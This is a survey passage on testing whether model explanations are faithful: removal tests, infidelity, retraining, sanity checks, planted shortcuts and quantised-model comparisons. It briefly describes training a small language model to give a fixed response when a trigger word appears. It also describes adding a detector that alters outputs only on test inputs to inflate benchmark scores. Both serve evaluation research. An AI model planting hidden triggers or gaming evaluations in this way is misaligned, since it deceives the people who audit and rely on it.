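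For images, sharp heatmaps do better on deletion and spread-out ones do better on insertion, according to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022). Some studies, such as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number. This makes methods easier to rank, but it doesn't show which of the two tests a heatmap did well on.

The tester also has to choose a filler for the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant grey for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. When an oval patch is restored on a plain background, its sharp edges may lead the classifier to label it a balloon, and blurring avoids those edges. Blurring works badly for deletion because a good classifier can often infer the missing detail from the surrounding image.

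### Infidelity

The tests above use only the ranking of the features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a test of the attribution's actual numbers:

infidelity = average over I of ( Σ Iᵢφᵢ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

I is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution the tester chooses. The first term is the fall in score that the attribution φ predicts for this change, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better, and zero means every prediction was correct.

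In the film review, let each word count as 1 when present and 0 when absent. Removing "great", "never" or "dull" alone lowers the score by 0.10, 0.60 or 0.20, respectively. An attribution with exactly these values has zero infidelity if the test removes one word at a time. But it predicts that removing "never" and "dull" together will lower the score by 0.80, when the score falls by only 0.05. No attribution can correctly predict the effects of both the single-word removals and the joint removal here, because the words interact.

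Yeh and colleagues prove that several popular methods are each optimal for a different choice of I, the change made to the input. The gradient is the best attribution when I is a tiny change to one feature at a time. Occlusion, which blanks out each feature and records the fall in score, is best when I removes one whole feature at a time. Shapley values are best under a particular weighting of all possible sets of features. By choosing I, a tester can therefore decide in advance which method will score best, perhaps without realising it.

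Methods with the completeness property, such as integrated gradients, pass trivially if the test only replaces the whole input with the baseline, as Sarpong and Commey note. An attribution that swapped the contributions of two features would also pass.

Tiny input changes are a bad way to test explanations of a compressed model that rounds its activations. After such a change, rounding usually leaves the output the same, so an explanation that assigned zero to every feature would look almost perfect. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing random squares rather than single pixels, because the surrounding pixels usually contain much the same information as a single missing one.

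### Unfamiliar inputs

The main fault of all these tests is that they run the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data, such as photographs with grey holes or sentences with half the words missing. The score may fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because it lacks evidence the model needs.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their ResNet-50 image classifier correctly classified 76.68% of intact images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained most of the information needed, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

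Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this argument incomplete. For a single trained model, the cause of the fall in score is clear, because only the features were replaced. A network trained on damaged images is a different model. They object instead that a model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights, while people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

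One example is a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a mask token, a placeholder for hidden text, always produces the same input, which was not in the sentiment training data. Each explanation is then a comparison between a real word's score and the same arbitrary number, the model's score for the mask token.

This problem could also distort comparisons between an original model and its compressed version. If the two respond differently to grey holes, a difference in their faithfulness scores could come from the holes rather than the explanations.

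Unfamiliar inputs are a bigger problem for insertion than for deletion, because insertion starts from an image made entirely of filler. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found in *Back to the Baseline* that 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while 80% of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. They also found that the model confidently recognised objects in images made entirely of filler.

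Even when the score stays high, the model may be relying on different internal features. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes heatmaps optimised for the insertion test whose scores stayed high after the researchers disabled the internal features that had supported the original prediction. The model was using other features to reach the same answer from the altered images.

The ranking of explanation methods can also depend on the filler. Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on more than 15 methods with over 2,000 images, and the ranking changed a lot from one filler to another. They prove that this happens even for linear models. In the lender's original model, income contributed 1.40 to the score and years in the job contributed 1.50, so replacing each value with zero makes years in the job look more important. Adding the same random noise to each value makes income look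 more important, because income has a weight of 0.70 and years in the job has a weight of 0.30.

People can manipulate the scores from these tests because altered inputs look different from normal ones. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes adding a detector that recognises altered texts and changes the model's output only for those. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness score of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65 without affecting the model's accuracy on normal texts. A good score from a vendor's own test is therefore weak evidence unless someone else can repeat the test.

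### Retraining

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the most important pixels, from 10% to 90% of each image, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger fall in accuracy means a better explanation method. Hooker and colleagues also tested their procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and a ranking that wrongly put those 4 last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features had been removed.

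On real images, gradients, integrated gradients and a related method were no better than random rankings. The only methods that clearly beat random were two that combine many noisy heatmaps. The experiment required creating 540 altered datasets and training five networks for each setting, which is far more work than most teams can do for a routine check.

A more basic drawback of retraining is that the new networks are not the deployed model that needs explaining. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the original model was very likely using the removed pixels. The difference is greater for a compressed model, because the tester would have to compress every retrained network too. ROAR is better suited to choosing an explanation method for a type of data than to checking one model's explanations.

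*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that the argument can fail. Its counterexample has two features that are independent coin flips, and the correct answer always equals the first. Suppose a model wrongly relies on the second feature. A faithful explanation identifies that feature, but removing it leaves the first, so the retrained network still gets every answer right and the explanation gets a poor ROAR score. A rule that always picks the first feature, regardless of the model, gets the best possible score.

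They also found that, on real images, blurring a heatmap improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add any information about the model. Blurring makes the removed area more compact, and compact holes destroy more of the information in a picture. On a set of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 62% accuracy when 90% of the pixels were missing at random, but only 5% when the missing pixels formed one randomly placed rectangle.

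Hase and colleagues suggest a kind of retraining that takes less computation, in which the model being explained is itself trained on damaged inputs. They added a copy of each training text with most of its words hidden at random. Accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on average, while robustness to missing words improved by up to 22.9 points. Comprehensiveness fell by up to 24 points on a 100-point scale, which suggests that much of the earlier score had come from the inputs being unfamiliar to the model.

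Unlike ROAR, this approach tests the model that people will use. But it requires control over the training, so someone who has only downloaded a quantised file can't use it. A team that already trains during compression, for quantisation or distillation, could add the damaged copies then.

### Soft masking and realistic fillers

Soft masking changes the input less drastically. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) keep every word in place but randomly set some of the numbers in its embedding to zero. For a word with an importance of 0.8, they zero about 80% of the numbers when measuring comprehensiveness and keep about 80% when measuring sufficiency. This uses the whole attribution, so the tester doesn't have to choose a cut-off.

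Researchers checked how often each test scored a real explanation higher than a random one. Soft masking raised this rate from 39.4% to 52.9% for comprehensiveness and from 34.9% to 46.2% for sufficiency. These are clear improvements, but chance would give 50%, so the tests aren't reliable enough to judge a single explanation, with or without soft masking. Soft masking also requires access to the embeddings and adds randomness of its own, and a half-erased embedding is still unlike the model's normal input.

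Another remedy is to replace the missing parts with something closer to the inputs the model was trained on. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words by measuring how much accuracy the model kept. Mask tokens and a setting that makes the model ignore the chosen words preserved accuracy best. Replacing embeddings with zeros was up to 10 points worse than using mask tokens. Averaging over likely words suggested by another language model was slow and often more than 10 points worse than the best option. These results come from BERT and a close relative, which learned to handle mask tokens in their original training, so the findings may not apply to newer language models without a mask token.

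For images, one option is ROAD, which fills each removed pixel with an estimate from its neighbours plus some noise. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of pruned models for vehicles, uses ROAD because it leaves no obvious holes in the image and doesn't require retraining the model. But Song and colleagues found that ROAD shares a weakness with ROAR, since blurring the heatmaps improved their ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

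Picard and colleagues found that the existing fillers that removed the most information produced the strangest images, while those that looked natural left too much information behind. Inpainting, in which another network fills the hole with plausible content, did not solve this problem. A network given the rest of a dog may well paint the missing ear back in.

Their own filler is an image optimised to produce zero activations in the model's second-to-last layer. It improves the trade-off, but generating it normally requires gradients, so a model that rounds its activations would need substitute gradients or a copy without the rounding. An original model and its compressed version would also get different fillers, which makes their scores harder to compare.

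### Why the criteria disagree

Even a perfect filler would not make the tests agree. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features for which a different explanation scores best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The model's score with all four features is 20, and removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two highest-ranked features.

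| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution exactly matches the effect of removing each feature alone. But features 3 and 4 are largely redundant, so removing either one lowers the score only a little, while removing both lowers it by 19. Adding a feature to this model never lowers the score, so the example doesn't depend on a word like "dull" that counts for the answer in one context and against it in another.

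Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria measure different quantities and that better measurement would not make them agree, because they disagree even when computed exactly. In their view, asking for an accurate explanation does not specify what the explanation should mean. If a system highlights the word "never", a reader could take this to mean that the decision depended on the word or that the word was enough to produce it.

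They break each criterion down into three choices:

- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs to run. Comprehensiveness uses one, the text without the named words, while infidelity uses many random changes.
- **Assessment:** which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, such as a large fall in score or a correct prediction of the fall.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine the results, for example by taking the mean or a correlation.

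They describe eight existing criteria in these terms and argue that each choice needs a justification based on the form of the explanation, the rules that apply to it and its purpose. When they tried this on the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants, the setting justified some choices and left others open, so the framework narrows the options but doesn't always leave a single test. It also doesn't cover ROAR, which changes the model as well as the input.

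Shanklin and colleagues cite other researchers who have concluded that some faithfulness metrics are too unreliable for real use. The framework only partly solves this problem. It can show that comprehensiveness is the right test for a given purpose, but the result may still depend on how the model reacts to a grey square.

### Choosing a test and reporting the result

The choice should start from what the explanation's readers will take it to mean.

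| Intended meaning | Suitable test | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| The decision depended on these features | Comprehensiveness or deletion | High comprehensiveness; small deletion area |
| These features were enough for the decision | Sufficiency or insertion | Low sufficiency; large insertion area |
| Each number shows how much a feature affects the score | Infidelity, with realistic changes | Close to zero |
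| This method finds informative features in this kind of data | ROAR | Large fall in accuracy after retraining |

An auditor who suspects that a pneumonia detector relies on a hospital's stamp in the image should remove the stamp and see how far the score falls. A clinician who wants to know whether the lungs alone support the diagnosis needs a sufficiency test, which keeps only the lungs and checks whether the score stays high. An explanation that has to meet both needs should pass each test separately, because averaging the results could hide a failure.

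Whatever the test, the tester should run it on the deployed model. Raw scores from an original model and its compressed version are not directly comparable. If the original gives an answer a probability of 0.95 and the compressed model gives it 0.60, the compressed model's comprehensiveness can't exceed 0.60, however good the explanation is. Zhao and Aletras use a normalised version, which divides the fall by the largest fall one would expect:

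normalised comprehensiveness = [ f(x) − f(x without R) ] / [ f(x) − f(blank input) ]

They set negative falls to zero. The ratio becomes unstable when the model scores a blank input nearly the same as the real one, so the blank input's score is worth checking first.

Each model also needs its own random baseline that removes the same number of features and uses the same filler. Ten random draws, as in ERASER, are a reasonable minimum. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides every score by the random baseline's score, so a value above 1 means better than random.

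Scattered random pixels are too weak a baseline for heatmaps. Song and colleagues' results suggest also comparing against random blocks about as compact as the heatmap's regions. Hooker and colleagues also used an edge filter, which outlines the objects in an image without using the model. If a heatmap does no better than these baselines, the test has not shown that it reflects the model's computation.

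A low sufficiency score is especially easy to get by searching. Hase and colleagues let several methods run the model the same number of times, typically 1,000. Trying random sets of words and keeping the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. If a method searches for the explanation that scores best on one test, the tester should judge it by a different test.

It is also best to use at least two fillers, neither of which is the explanation method's baseline. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) fills gaps with the dataset's average colour because integrated gradients often uses black as its baseline. If two explanation methods swap ranks when the filler changes, the test has not shown that either is better.

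A report of the results should include:

- the exact model file, the score used (probability or the raw value behind it) and the class it refers to
- the filler, and the score the model gives to an input made entirely of filler
- the fractions removed and the rule for turning an attribution into a set of features
- the number of inputs, the random baselines and how much the results vary
- the result of each test separately, including any that disagree

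## Testing explanation methods on cases with a known answer

In a removal test, testers judge which features mattered by replacing them with filler and measuring how much the model's score changes. Filler unlike the data the model was trained on can distort that change. Testers can avoid much of this problem by training a model whose important features they already know. For example, if a model can only succeed by using a watermark, a good explanation of it has to point to the watermark.

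Ordinary photographs don't have a known correct heatmap. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that the outline of a bird is not necessarily the correct heatmap for "bird", because the classifier may also use the background.

### Randomising the weights

The simplest test relies on knowing that an explanation should change, without knowing what it should be. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed these steps:

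1. Explain an input to the trained model.
2. Replace the last layer's weights with random values and explain the same input again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the network has lost everything it learned.
4. Measure how similar each new explanation is to the first.

A tester could shuffle the stored integers within each layer of a quantised file, then explain the model again. If the explanation barely changes, it can't be describing what the model learned. For example, the compressed three-weight model stores 3, −2 and 0. Shuffling these to 0, 3 and −2 changes the contributions for the input (1, 1, 1) from 0.62, −0.413 and 0 to 0, 0.62 and −0.413.

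In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. They then compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backprop is a variant of gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Guided Backprop's map by Grad-CAM's. In the weight test, the heatmaps from these two methods hardly changed no matter how many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge filter.

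Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized, but so many contributions changed sign that their correlation with the originals fell to about zero. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image remains visible whatever the gradients are.

Later work found faults in the test itself. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did badly on weight randomisation but clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients on a removal test. They give two reasons why the randomisation test can mislead:

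- Pure noise passes easily. Two unrelated noise maps have almost no similarity, so the test rewards noisy methods.
- Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers ignore the surface of a lake, no layer above them can use it, and a faithful explanation should leave the lake blank both before and after.

The choice of images also affects the result. On an empty background, a handwritten digit is the only thing any network could respond to, so similar heatmaps for trained and random networks prove little. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both for a random network but only the relevant one for the trained network, so it passed the test.

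Weight randomisation can therefore flag methods that need further testing, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness, and it is a poor way to rank methods. *GeoXplain* (2026) interprets its own results for Aurora, a weather forecasting model, in this way. Integrated gradients and RISE gave nearly constant maps once all of Aurora's weights were random.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), also on weather forecasting, compared networks with different random weights. Their integrated-gradients maps resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's map.

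*Playing the network backward* (2026) treats a constant map as having zero similarity to any other map, which is the best possible result. This convention would be misleading for a compressed model that rounds its activations, because its gradients would all be zero and the resulting constant map would get a perfect score.

### Planting a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task, like a hospital's stamp on an X-ray. A tester plants one by adding a cue to the training images of one class, then trains a model and confirms that the model uses the cue. The explanation should highlight the cue.

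Confirming which features a model uses matters because it may have several ways to get the right answer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, checked an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. A model trained on it could classify images accurately from the animal, the background or both, so the explanation assumed to be correct was not reliable.

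Their own design forces the model to use the cue. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and added the cue to every image with a positive label. Nothing else in the images predicts the label, so a model that ignores the cue would be right only half the time on average. More generally, if the tester keeps each original label with probability r and flips it otherwise, the expected accuracy without the cue is at most the larger of r and 1 − r.

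Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of cue: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise and changes in brightness or hue. For the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they calculated

share on the cue = Σ |φᵢ| over the cue's region / Σ |φᵢ| over the whole image

This score should be close to 100%. SHAP did best of the five methods, averaging 69%, but a random heatmap would have scored about 40%, because the cue's region covered 40% of the image on average. The methods were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence, even though its absence was the reason for a negative answer.

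Attention weights did worse. Zhou and colleagues took a set of beer reviews with random labels and changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The models reached over 97% accuracy, which was possible only by using the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs.

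### Known and unknown shortcuts

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model relied on a cue by adding the cue to images that the model had placed in other classes. A model counted as relying on the cue if it then moved over 85% of these images to the cue's class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10% for every cue and class.

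One of their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, with a hospital tag on every image from the youngest group. Another identified dog breeds. The table shows the structural similarity between heatmaps of tagged images and a map that highlights only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Bone age, model uses tag | Bone age, normal model | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, normal model |
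|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but also when the model did not. For dogs, the normal model's gradient maps matched the tag slightly better than those of the model that relied on it. A heatmap that highlights a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag, unless a model known to ignore the tag gives a clearly different map. All the methods did poorly on a third kind of cue, a blurred background.

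People who don't suspect a shortcut face a harder task, because they may never look at an image that contains it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who weren't warned about shortcuts gave the faulty models a median rating of 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation.

Among those who were warned, only TCAV users rejected the faulty models, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects a class, so it only helps someone who already knows what to look for.

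*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It shows that structural similarity is hard to interpret, because in a toy task with a known cue, heatmaps of pure noise scored nearly as high as ideal ones (0.965 against 1.000). This also casts doubt on the scores in the table.

They instead trained a classifier to tell from a heatmap whether the model behind it used a shortcut. It learned from 140 models and was tested on 60 others that classified simple shapes. It was right 80% of the time for a planted square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing. Heatmaps can therefore contain evidence of a shortcut that people often can't see. But the classifier had learned from models with the same cue, so this does not show that it would find an unexpected cue.

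### Planted words and weaker cues

Planted cues also work for language models. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They made two versions, one of which responded to the trigger more reliably but lost more of its other abilities. Each explanation method's score is the share of its attribution that fell on the trigger word.

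| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP (a faster approximation of Shapley values) | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The ranking is the same for both versions, but every method would seem to fail if we looked only at the first column. A poor score can come from a badly planted cue as well as from a bad explanation.

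Some newer studies vary the strength of the cue, which is more realistic because natural shortcuts rarely predict the label perfectly. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images, in steps of ten points, and trains a separate classifier at each level. The more a classifier relies on the block, the less attribution the genuine features should receive. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses a coloured patch, a background or an overall tint that matches the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of images, compared with 10% by chance.

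### Models with calculable contributions

A third kind of test compares the score a method gives each feature with a known correct value. Lee and colleagues wrote the weights of small networks by hand, so they knew exactly how each one worked. All seven methods they tested were almost perfect on a network that computes a weighted sum. On a network where some features cancel the effect of others, the mean squared error was 0.055 for sampled Shapley values, 0.175 for integrated gradients and 0.470 for KernelSHAP.

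This kind of test can also reveal software bugs. DeepLIFT, a method that compares activations with those for a baseline input, should have had an error near zero on one network, but Captum's version had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong case. With the step applied in the right case, the error fell to zero.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) tests nine explanation methods on three kinds of data. The images are silhouettes of artificial birds made of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. A part's true importance is the drop in the model's score when that part is removed. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the model is familiar with such images.

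| Data | Best overlap with the true importance | Worst overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Bird silhouettes | 0.38, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.29, LIME |
| Time series | 0.52, RISE | 0.01, KernelSHAP |
| Tables with three features | 0.98, gradients | 0.56, LIME |

An overlap of 1 would be perfect. On the silhouettes, LIME was best at separating the bird from the background, scoring 0.93 on a measure where chance is 0.50 and gradients scored at chance. LIME was worst at dividing the importance among the parts. KernelSHAP's failure on time series may be partly due to its settings, which treated every time step as a separate feature.

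Gradients do almost perfectly on tables largely because of how the test defines the right answer. It defines a feature's true importance as the change in score when the feature's value drops by one step out of 100, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated gradients instead measure the change in score over the whole distance from a baseline. As with infidelity, which method performs best depends partly on how the tester defines a contribution.

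The known answer also has to come from the model, not just from the rule that generated the data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) calculates the correct contributions for one of its datasets from the weights that produced the labels, then uses them to judge explanations of a trained network. If the network learned a slightly different rule, a faithful explanation would score lower than it should. Compression makes this more likely, because rounding or pruning can change the network's rule again.

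Researchers can also use known answers to test sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the activity's variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%.

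Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the logic of weight randomisation to autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, the autoencoders got similar interpretability scores whether the language model had been trained or had random weights.

### Do the results carry over to natural cues?

The main objection to these tests is that a method may find a planted watermark and still miss a natural shortcut. Planted cues are usually visible and confined to one place. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, which may leave no mark a person could point to. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues acknowledge that artificial data may lack the complexity of real cases, and recommend their tests as a complement to tests on real data.

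Lee and colleagues reply that only an artificial model guarantees a known answer, and that their networks imitate real situations, such as a drug that makes a normal temperature reading less reassuring. Failures are also more informative than successes, because there is little reason to trust a method with a subtle watermark if it misses an obvious one, while a method that finds the obvious one may still fail on scanner types.

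Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining the real model. Developers train similar models that must use a known feature, then check whether their chosen method finds it. The dry run is most informative when the known feature resembles the shortcut they fear the real model uses.

### A protocol for compressed models

Testing an explanation method for compressed models on a case with a known answer has to include the compression, because a compressed model may not use the same cues as the original. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that models with similar overall accuracy can behave very differently on a small set of images after pruning.

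In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) found that networks with less than 10% of their weights could stay accurate without becoming much more biased, but that bias increased with heavier pruning. Compression could therefore strengthen or weaken a planted shortcut.

The whole test would go as follows:

1. **Plant the cue.** Assign the labels at random and add the cue to the positive images. For a control, use the true labels and add the cue to random images from both classes.
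2. **Train both models** at full precision, with the same design as the real one. Confirm that the first uses the cue and the control does not.
3. **Compress both** with the real model's settings. Any data used to set the rounding scales or to distil a student should include images with the cue, or the student may never learn it.
4. **Confirm again on the compressed models.** Add the cue to images they classify as negative and count how many become positive. The 85% and 10% limits are reasonable starting points.
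5. **Explain the compressed models**, using the exact method and software planned for deployment. Compare the share of attribution on the cue with the cue's share of the image and with the control's result.
6. **Explain the full-precision models too**, to see whether a failure began with compression or was there before.

The fourth step determines how to read the fifth:

| Compressed model uses the cue | Explanation highlights the cue | Conclusion |
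|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The method found the shortcut |
| Yes | No | The method missed it |
| No | Yes | False alarm, perhaps because the explanation came from the original model |
| No | No | Correct, even if the original's explanation highlighted the cue |

Without the fourth step, a tester could mistake the last case for a failure of the explanation, when compression had in fact removed the shortcut.

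A brief literature search found no published study that does all of this. The closest is *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026), which reports 168 weight-randomisation checks alongside tests of 8-bit medical image classifiers. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) evaluates heatmaps of pruned networks, but on ordinary photographs, where nobody knows the correct heatmap.

Someone with only a downloaded quantised file can't plant a cue in that model. If the full-precision version is public, though, they can train a copy with the cue and quantise it the same way. Otherwise, they can still shuffle the weights in the file if their software can edit it.

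## Comparing a quantised model with the original

A team comparing a quantised model with the original should compare the models' answers before their explanations. An explanation shows what supported one particular answer, so if the models give different answers, their explanations should differ too.

### Individual decisions

Two models can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. If each is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, they might make the same 20 mistakes, or they might share none and disagree on 40. The agreement rate, the share of cases on which both models give the same answer, is 100% in the first situation and 60% in the second. Measuring it doesn't require the correct answers, so a team can also do it on live data.

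*Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) describes three kinds of disagreement: only the original is right, only the compressed model is right, or both are wrong but give different answers. The first two offset each other in the overall accuracy, and the third doesn't affect it.

Kamal and Talbert (2025), in *Downsized and Compromised?*, studied small networks that predict reoffending, severe injury and hiring from tabular personal data. They made 8-bit versions with quantisation-aware training. The table gives averages over ten repetitions of the whole procedure.

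| Prediction | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, 8-bit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 82.6% | 82.0% | 89.6% |
| Severe injury | 84.0% | 83.8% | 96.0% |
| Hiring | 77.8% | 77.8% | 97.0% |

On the reoffending data, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but about one defendant in ten got a different prediction. Some of these changes may come from extra training rather than rounding, because quantisation-aware training and the fine-tuning after it both adjust the weights.

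Kamal and Talbert also tested whether the changes favoured one answer. Their chi-squared test counts how often each model gives each answer and calculates

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

O is an observed count, and E is the count expected if both models predicted reoffending at the same rate. In one run, the original predicted that 238 of 605 women would reoffend and the 8-bit model predicted 213, so E is their average, 225.5. For women predicted not to reoffend, the counts are 367 and 392, and E is 379.5. This gives a χ² of about 2, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

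They call a compression unfaithful if the χ² test is significant. By this rule, the 8-bit hiring model failed in 8 of 10 runs and the reoffending model in only 1, although the reoffending model changed a much larger share of its decisions. This happens because the test compares only the total numbers of yes and no decisions. If 100 people switch from yes to no and another 100 from no to yes, χ² is zero.

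Statistical significance also depends on the size of the test set. The hiring test set had about 13,600 people, so 97% agreement means about 400 decisions changed. A net shift of about 160 decisions towards one answer is then enough to be statistically significant.

The chi-squared test also treats the two sets of predictions as if they were for different people. McNemar's test is better suited to comparing two models on the same people. It calculates (b − c)² / (b + c), where b and c are the numbers of decisions that changed in each direction. With 400 changed decisions, it would detect a net shift of about 40. Neither test replaces the agreement rate, which shows how many people got a different decision.

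Overall figures can also hide changes that affect one group. When Kamal and Talbert tested the 8-bit reoffending model by race, 1 run in 10 showed a significant shift, which came entirely from African American defendants. When they tested it by age, 3 runs in 10 showed a significant shift.

An agreement rate needs a baseline because other routine steps also change decisions. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares 16-bit and 8-bit versions of three small language models on 307,900 decisions. The two versions of each model agreed on 98.9% to 99.2% of decisions, and accuracy changed by at most 0.018 points. But merging a separately trained set of weight adjustments into the 16-bit model, which in theory should not change its answers, had already changed 0.45% to 0.68% of decisions, and quantisation changed less than twice as many.

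### Correctness agreement

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose a different measure. Correctness agreement is the share of questions that both models answer correctly. They prove that accuracy only limits its range:

max(0, A + B − 1) ≤ correctness agreement ≤ min(A, B)

A and B are the accuracies of the two models. If both are 60%, correctness agreement can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

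They tested four language models at 8 to 2 bits on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The highest correctness agreement was 68.2%, for a 6-bit version of Mistral-7B on ARC, a set of school science questions. Rababah and colleagues take this to mean that 31.8% of decisions flipped, but that figure includes questions both models got wrong. The published accuracies, 80.8% for the original and 71.0% for the 6-bit version, give the full breakdown:

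| | 6-bit version right | 6-bit version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 68.2% | 12.6% |
| Original wrong | 2.8% | 16.4% |

So 15.4% of answers changed between right and wrong. Even this may overstate the effect of rounding. On the same benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.1% at full precision, 64.2% at 8 bits and 64.5% at 4 bits. Rounding errors are far larger at 4 bits than at 8, yet the 4-bit score was no lower, so the loss probably has another cause, such as a difference in how the researchers ran or scored the original. The models in *Chinese Decision* used the same 8-bit format and agreed with their originals about 99% of the time.

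Quantisation is more likely to change a model's answer when the original model was uncertain. Hua, Lotfi and Chen, in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, studied 50 quantised models and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. A team can therefore predict many of the likely changes by checking where the original model had low confidence.

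### Measuring the similarity of explanations

Once a team knows where the models agree, it can compare their explanations of those inputs and deal with the others separately. Researchers most often use the Pearson correlation:

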